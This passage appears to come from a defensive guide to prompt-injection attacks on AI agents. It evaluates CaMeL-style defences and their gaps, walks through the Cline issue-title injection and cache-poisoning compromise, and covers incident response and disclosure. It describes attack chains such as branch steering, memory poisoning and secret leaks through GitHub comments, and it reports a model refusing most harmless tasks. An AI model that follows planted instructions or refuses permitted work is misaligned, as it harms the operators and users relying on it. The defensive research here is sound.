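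CaMeL also reduces task completion less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on AssetOpsBench, in which one agent delegates professional tasks to four others. Using CaMeL for every agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers ran CaMeL without security policies, so the reduction would probably be larger with strict policies.

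### Gaps in CaMeL and later designs

CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this with an agent that coordinated two others, one that read a database of job applicants and one that sent messages. A user asked for a summary to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained an instruction to send the information to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything in those instructions as trusted and planned to email the outside address as well.

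Their improved version, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Its interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the messaging agent's privileged model can't read the planted text. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded across five models without CaMeL, compared with 0.2% with ordinary CaMeL and none with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL's task completion rate was about 3 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's.

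Garby and colleagues found a different problem in the way CaMeL tracks secrets. Suppose a program starts with a public note that a customer is rich and erases the note if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the note stays and CaMeL still treats it as public, even though it now reveals something about the secret balance. A later step could then send an email based on the note. This may be hard to exploit because an outsider can't write CaMeL's plan directly, but the tracking isn't a complete guarantee.

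Garby and colleagues built an alternative called Randori and used a computer-checked proof to verify its interpreter's security properties. Before Randori's planning model reads any real outside data, it can mark a particular untrusted value as acceptable for a particular purpose. With its restrictions on, Randori completed 36 of 48 banking runs using GPT-5.2, twice as many as CaMeL with policies. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs.

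In both of those runs, the user had asked the agent to make the payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a malicious payment request. Randori could have blocked the attack only by refusing to make any payment based on an untrusted file. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL had failed on the same kind of task in its developers' tests. Tracking where data came from can't help much when the user has told the agent to follow the instructions in that data.

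CaMeL also normally checks its policies as each tool call happens. Suppose a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network, but its plan leaves out that step. The agent might investigate for a long time before it tries to disconnect the computer and CaMeL stops it. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the plan before the agent calls any tool. It examines the possible paths through the plan's code, and if one breaks a rule, it sends the location of the problem to the privileged model, which can try to repair the plan. Checks that depend on actual values, such as a recipient's address, still have to wait until the plan runs. *CaMeLoT* also simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

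Planning everything in advance is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model prepare for possible obstacles, such as a cookie notice on a website. The plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the leading models' performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

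It also remained vulnerable to what Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. An attacker can put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement, so that the agent tries to close it and opens a malicious site instead. The plan already included dealing with cookie notices, so the attacker hasn't added a step. A policy can't easily catch this, because a click at a given point on the screen could mean almost anything.

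Other designs are more flexible. *CARI* (2026) describes Progent as programmable control over an agent's privileges. In *SecureClaw*'s tests, Progent completed 59 of 97 harmless tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL, but at least 20 of the 629 attacks succeeded. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents TACIT, which uses a programming language's type system to track what code may do with data. TACIT lets the model act in an ordinary loop and completed about as many AgentDojo tasks as CaMeL. The benchmark counted only one attack against TACIT as successful. In that case, the agent booked the correct hotel, but its reply quoted a review recommending another hotel and so contained the name the benchmark was checking for.

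### Approval for irreversible steps

Some permitted actions, such as deleting a customer's account, can do serious harm if done by mistake. The harness can hold these calls until a person approves them. The approval request should show the exact account, recipient or amount, because a misled model might describe the action incorrectly. Each approval should apply only to that call, so the agent can't change the details afterwards.

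Human approval can stop only the harm that the reviewer recognises. An employee who sees a real order and a plausible complaint may approve an improper £30 refund, even without the approval fatigue that affects developers. The CaMeL paper also lists user fatigue as a limitation. Meta acknowledges that human approval may be disruptive or ineffective for agents that work in the background.

The operator can reduce approval requests by asking only when something is unusual. In Willison's example, CaMeL can write to a trusted address without asking the user. An action may also not need approval if it can be reversed, as when a service keeps deleted data for two days.

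### Model training and classifiers

The last group of controls is meant to make the model recognise or ignore an attack. Developers can train the model to prioritise its operator's instructions, and operators can mark outside text as data or use a separate classifier to look for injections. David C accepts that marking can make attacks harder but warns against blocking known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

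These measures belong last because they can all fail without warning, but they cover some cases that the stricter controls can't. For example, when a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, a well-trained model might detect a suspicious payment request even though every label and permission is correct.

A cautious model may refuse legitimate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their multi-agent test. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark with attacks, so it might refuse less often in ordinary use. The refusal count is also hard to reconcile with their report that Fable 5 completed 69% of the same tasks without CaMeL. Operators should therefore measure refusals on their own deployment's tasks.

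### The Agent Control Standard

Operators currently have to assemble most of these controls themselves. In September 2026, OWASP announced that its generative AI security project had received the Agent Control Standard as a donation. OWASP says the standard extends its guidance towards "practical runtime enforcement", meaning controls applied while an agent is working. The announcement doesn't list the standard's technical requirements or name the donor.

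The clearest endorsement in the announcement comes from Rick Caccia, chief executive of WitnessAI, a new sponsor of the OWASP project. He calls the standard an important step towards clear guidance on identity, governance, testing and controls. The announcement cites no independent test of the standard, so it gives operators no evidence that products following it resist attacks better than products that don't.

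### Better architecture or better models

People disagree about whether to concentrate on limiting the damage from an injection or on training models to resist it. David C favors limiting damage because he doubts that developers will ever completely prevent injection. He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that constrain what the system can do, regardless of the model's output. He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection, when companies built vulnerable databases into their websites and suffered about a decade of breaches before safer defaults became common.

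The best experimental evidence for Willison's position is that adaptive attackers defeated most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, and that participants in the Gray Swan competition found successful attacks against all 13 models. He adds that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is inadequate in application security, because an attacker will look for the other 1%. Some people in agent security agree. In OWASP's September announcement, Steve Wilson, the founder of its Top 10 for LLM Applications, recommends assuming that AI will sometimes fail and putting enforceable controls around it.

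The case for better models rests on how quickly their results have improved. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran the same 949 attacks on five models without CaMeL:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% |

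GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and completed the most tasks. Adding CaMeL to it would have brought no measurable benefit in this test and left more tasks unfinished. Anthropic's recent models have also done very well, with no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Architectural defences also limit the generality that many people want from an agent. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Willison, 2025) describes a paper by 11 researchers whose designs gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

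These results are less conclusive than they look. Flash Lite's low attack success rate probably reflects its limited ability, since it completed only about a quarter of the harmless tasks. The attacks came from a benchmark that is more than two years old, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5 might still fail against stronger, adaptive attacks. Even for attacks like those tested, zero successes in 949 runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.4%.

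Whether 0.4% is low enough depends on what a successful attack can do. Suppose the furniture shop receives 1,000 malicious tickets a year and four of them work. If each yields a refund of up to £50, the shop loses at most £200 and could reasonably rely on the model. But if any of the four could lead the agent to copy the whole customer database, even a lower success rate would not be enough, and the shop should restrict the agent's access before relying on the model.

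David C's position is therefore stronger for agents that can cause serious or irreversible harm, while better models may be enough when the possible losses are small. Operators can also combine strict limits with better models. The strongest models lost the least usefulness under CaMeL, so a company that upgrades its model may be able to adopt stricter limits than before.

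## Responding to a suspected case

If someone uses a ticket to trick the furniture shop's agent into refunding an order that arrived undamaged, the payment records will show an ordinary refund. The agent used its own account, the amount was within the limit, and the money went back to the customer's card. The shop may never suspect anything, and if it does, it won't be able to tell what happened from the payment records alone.

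### Why tool abuse is hard to notice

Security software often looks for an unfamiliar login, a malicious program or a connection to an unknown server. A misled agent may produce none of these signs. Its calls are valid and come from an identity the service expects, and the stolen data can leave through a permitted channel. In the Comment and Control attacks on CI agents, the agents leaked secrets through GitHub comments and an ordinary code push.

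The instruction that misled the agent may also be hard to find. Microsoft saw attackers hide instructions in public repositories using HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display. An investigator who opens an affected issue on GitHub's website could conclude it is harmless, so it is important to read the raw text.

Losses can grow large before anyone detects an attack. The Next Web describes a case at an unnamed company in which attackers altered a purchasing agent's memory so that it applied an approval limit of $500,000 per order instead of the real limit of $10,000. The agent approved $5 million of fraudulent orders before anyone noticed, which would take at least ten orders even at the false limit. Checking each order against the real limit would have caught the first one over $10,000.

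Where no such limit exists, the operator can look for actions that don't fit the request, such as a support agent opening an account unrelated to the ticket. The operator can also leave a fake credential where the agent could find it but has no reason to use it. Any attempt to use the credential is a strong sign that something is wrong.

### What to log

To reconstruct a case, an investigator needs to connect what the agent read with what it did. The table shows the minimum record for the improper refund.

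| What to record | What it helps to establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The content the agent read, and its source | Whether an outsider's text could have misled the agent | The full ticket, including any hidden text |
| Each tool call, with its arguments and result | What the agent did, and whether it succeeded | The order number, the amount and the payment system's reply |
| The identity used | Which credential to revoke, and where else to look | The agent's own account, in a session started by that ticket |
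| Who or what approved the call | Which control failed | The rule that allows refunds of up to £50 |

The log should keep the content exactly as the agent received it. A link isn't enough, because an attacker can later edit the issue or web page it points to. Recording the model and harness versions, and any instruction files they loaded, will help the operator reproduce the case.

Such a log can hold secrets. If an agent reads a password file, the log records the password in the result of the call. SecurityWeek reports that the attack on Anthropic's review agent could reveal credentials in the GitHub Actions log, which outsiders can often read if the repository is public. The harness can replace each known secret with a fingerprint, a short code calculated from it, so that investigators can tell which secret leaked without seeing it. The harness won't recognize a secret that the agent has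 encoded, so the operator should also restrict who can read the log.

The agent should not be able to change its own log. The log will contain whatever text misled the agent, and that text could also mislead a second agent that the operator uses to analyse the log. The second agent should have no tools except one for reading the log.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding agent that developers install as an editor extension or a command-line program. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a GitHub workflow in which Claude read and answered new issues. Anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow, and Claude could run shell commands.

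There are two detailed accounts of what followed, Rizwan (2026), in *Post-mortem*, for Cline, and adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan. They agree on how an attacker could get from an issue to a release:

1. The attacker puts instructions in an issue's title, and Claude runs the attacker's code on the runner.
2. The code forces genuine files out of the build cache, a store of downloaded software libraries that the repository's jobs share, and puts altered files in their place.
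3. Cline's nightly release job loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code.
4. The code copies the tokens that the job uses to publish Cline.

The issue workflow had few permissions of its own. It could read the code but not change it, and the only secrets directly exposed to it were the job's restricted GitHub token and the key for Anthropic's model. But it shared a cache with the nightly release job, which had much more valuable credentials. The nightly job's tokens could also publish Cline's normal releases, so keeping nightly and normal releases in separate workflows gave little protection.

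Khan tested the issue-title attack on a copy of the repository, using his own API key. Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition, followed his instruction in every attempt. The instruction presented installing a helper program as a routine step, and Claude had no chance to inspect what the installation would run.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue workflow |
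| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately through GitHub and emails Cline's security address |
| 8 and 18 January | Khan emails a Cline developer, then messages the chief executive on X, and gets no reply |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in a way that suggests a poisoned cache |
| 7 February | Khan emails again and receives only a ticket number |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings; within 30 minutes Cline removes the vulnerable workflows and starts replacing credentials |
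| 10 February | Someone anonymous tells Khan that they hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline, and he passes this on |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old publishing token |
| 17 February, 3:26 a.m. Pacific time | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of the command-line program, 2.3.0 |
| 17 February, 11:23 a.m. | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0, then withdraws its support for 2.3.0 and revokes the correct token |

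The unauthorised version differed from the previous release only in its version number and an added installation script. The script installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program that users had not asked for. Rizwan reasonably describes the effect on users as low, but that was because of what the attacker chose to install. An installation script can run other commands, and the attacker could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords.

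It isn't certain that the attacker came in through the issue-reading agent. Khan recognised the failed nightly jobs because their final clean-up step produced no output, a known sign of an open-source tool he had written to demonstrate cache poisoning. He calls the issue workflow the most obvious route but says the starting point is unclear. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have used the workflow but doesn't identify an issue that did so. If the attacker did use the agent, the theft happened by 9 February, when Cline removed the workflow, so the attacker no longer needed the agent on 17 February.

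The number of affected installations is also unknown, and Cline's post-mortem gives no count. *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before the clean version appeared. One machine can download a package several times, and a download doesn't always lead to an installation. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, which confirms that the release reached real machines. The unauthorised release did not include Cline's extensions for Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors, which have a far larger audience.

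### Thirty-nine days and the wrong token

Cline did not answer Khan's private report for 39 days, but it removed the workflows within half an hour once he published his findings. It later told him its response time had been unacceptable. The suspicious failures began 30 days after his report, so a prompt response might have prevented the theft.

Publishing the flaw also revealed it to other attackers. But Khan had tried four ways to reach Cline, and the techniques were already public, so waiting longer may not have been safer. Rizwan says that Cline is setting deadlines for handling reports and will monitor its security address and GitHub's reporting system.

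When Cline replaced its credentials on 9 February, someone deleted the wrong npm token. The team then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed no active ones. The stolen token was still active, but it did not appear on that page.

Cline had another chance to find the mistake when Khan forwarded the anonymous message. The sender might have been able to prove that the tokens still worked, but Cline replied the next day that they were no longer valid. On 17 February, Cline told Khan that it should have investigated his warning more carefully "rather than treating our rotation as complete".

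Cline now tests whether the old credential still works or matches its fingerprint, instead of relying on a management page. It has also replaced its long-lived npm tokens with identity federation.

### The order of response

Cline's experience suggests responding to a suspected case first with steps that limit further damage and protect evidence, then with steps that can take days.

1. Stop the trigger. Disable the workflow, inbox or schedule that starts the agent, as well as any other job that might use files the agent has touched. In Cline's case, stopping only the issue workflow would have left the nightly job free to load a poisoned cache. Don't delete the agent's working folder or its memory yet.

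2. Preserve the logs. Copy the job logs, the agent's conversation, the original text of any issue or email, and the files and cache entries that the agent could write. This should take minutes. If somebody is already using a stolen credential, revoke it immediately and have a colleague copy the logs.

3. Revoke every credential the agent could reach, directly or through another job, and verify each one. The best test is a harmless request with the old credential, which the service should refuse. Many services show a token only once, so the operator may have no copy to test. In that case, match its fingerprint or revoke all the tokens on the account. Look for new tokens too, because an attacker with enough access may have created some.

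4. Check what went out or went in under the agent's authority. This includes published packages, merged code, comments, emails and payments. Begin with the day the weakness appeared, even if the first visible damage came much later.

5. Look for instructions left behind. An attacker may have changed a file that the agent loads as standing instructions, its saved memory, its list of MCP servers or a script that starts automatically. Restoring a clean model or harness doesn't remove any of these.

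6. Restore the service with less access than before. Repeat the original attack on a safe copy, with several different wordings, from an account with only the attacker's privileges. Cline removed its issue agent entirely and says that any future automation will be read-only, with no shell access.

The operator should tell users what to do as soon as the advice is reliable. Cline told people with version 2.3.0 to update and to remove OpenClaw separately, because updating Cline would not uninstall it. It is dangerous to give advice before verifying that the old credentials have stopped working, as Cline did on 11 February when it told users that they needed to take no action.

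Sometimes the operator has to stop distribution before knowing the extent of the problem. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own GitHub repositories while it investigated a breach. According to researchers, hackers had planted malware that would steal credentials when someone opened the code in a tool such as Claude Code or Gemini CLI. Closing that many repositories is disruptive, but leaving them open would have let the malware reach more developers.

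### How to check past releases

Cline's audit shows how much work the fourth step can involve. Its final version covered releases on four distribution channels over 58 days, from 21 December to 17 February. An operator who kept logs for only 30 days could not have properly investigated the first half of that period.

An earlier audit had found that authorised accounts published every npm version, but this could not rule out a stolen token, because a thief using one also publishes under an authorised account. Cline also downloaded every npm package from the original exposure period and compared it file by file with the source code, which would reveal an added script like the one in 2.3.0.

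For Visual Studio Code and OpenVSX, Rizwan reports that every version matched a tag in the repository and an authorised release job. This check would expose a version that someone published directly with a stolen token. But a poisoned cache runs the attacker's code inside an authorised job, so a tampered extension could pass it. Nothing suggests that this happened, but comparing the contents of the extensions would have given stronger evidence.

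The signed proof of origin that Cline now attaches to its npm packages has the same limitation. It ties a package to a particular job and version of the code, but doesn't prove that every file the job used was clean. Cline has therefore stopped using the shared cache in jobs that handle publishing credentials. It also checked the main branch for unauthorised changes, which matters because a comparison with the source code is useful only if nobody has tampered with that code.

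### The dispute over advisories and identifiers

Cline published a security advisory, a public notice that identifies a flaw and the affected versions, after the unauthorised release. The GitHub Advisory Database entry, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), is dated 19 February, two days after the release. Anthropic, Google and GitHub issued no advisory or CVE identifier for Comment and Control. Vulnerability scanners depend on these identifiers, so they could not warn anyone still using an older version.

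According to The Next Web, Anthropic received the report in October 2025. Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens and confirmed that it could. It then raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10, paid the bounty in November, and updated the security section of its documentation. Customers who had already installed the product could have learned of the risk there only if they reread it. The public account of the attack did not appear until April 2026.

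GitHub first called the Copilot finding a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. It later described the problem as an architectural limitation, which is the closest any of the three came to publicly explaining why it didn't issue an advisory. Google's bug bounty team writes in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that "we buy bugs, not silence" and that it doesn't try to control what researchers disclose. That policy doesn't commit Google to warning customers itself.

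The Next Web suggests a broader reason: the industry has no established way to disclose such flaws. An advisory normally tells users which version fixes the problem. With prompt injection, the weakness is partly in the model's behaviour, and a new system prompt or filter may make an attack harder without preventing it. A vendor might worry that naming a fixed version would give customers false confidence.

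This is a good reason to word an advisory carefully, but not to withhold one. Anthropic and Google had both made fixes, so customers could benefit from updating. An advisory could have said that the update stopped the reported attack and that similar attacks might still work.

All three companies were silent about one group of attacks, but at least two have published notices for later flaws. GitHub Advisory Database's *Gemini CLI* (2026), published on 24 April, appears to cover the Gemini CLI flaw that Novee Security found. Google Cloud's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026) gave what seems to be the same flaw a CVE identifier on 24 June, so a scanner that looks only for CVE identifiers would have missed it for the two months between the notices.

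In June, the CVE Program (2026) had a record for the Claude Code flaw that let an attacker recover secrets from Hugging Face download counts. The record gives version 2.1.163 as the fix and lists no known exploitation. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic has hired Lindsey Cerkovnik as head of vulnerability disclosure.

These records are an improvement for users, but they don't necessarily show a change of policy. Both concern faults in the harness that a new version could correct, such as a rule that allowed too much. Such flaws already received identifiers, including three for Anthropic's own Git MCP server that The Next Web mentioned in an April article. An advisory for an attack that the vendor can make harder but not prevent would be a clearer sign of change.

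A clean scan therefore doesn't prove that an agent is up to date. Operators should keep a list of the agents and GitHub actions they use, with version numbers, and read the vendors' release notes and security documentation for each. This is especially important when they pin an agent to a known version. Khan recommended pinning to Cline's users as protection against a malicious update, and it would have kept version 2.3.0 off their machines, but it also keeps out security fixes that the vendor never announced.
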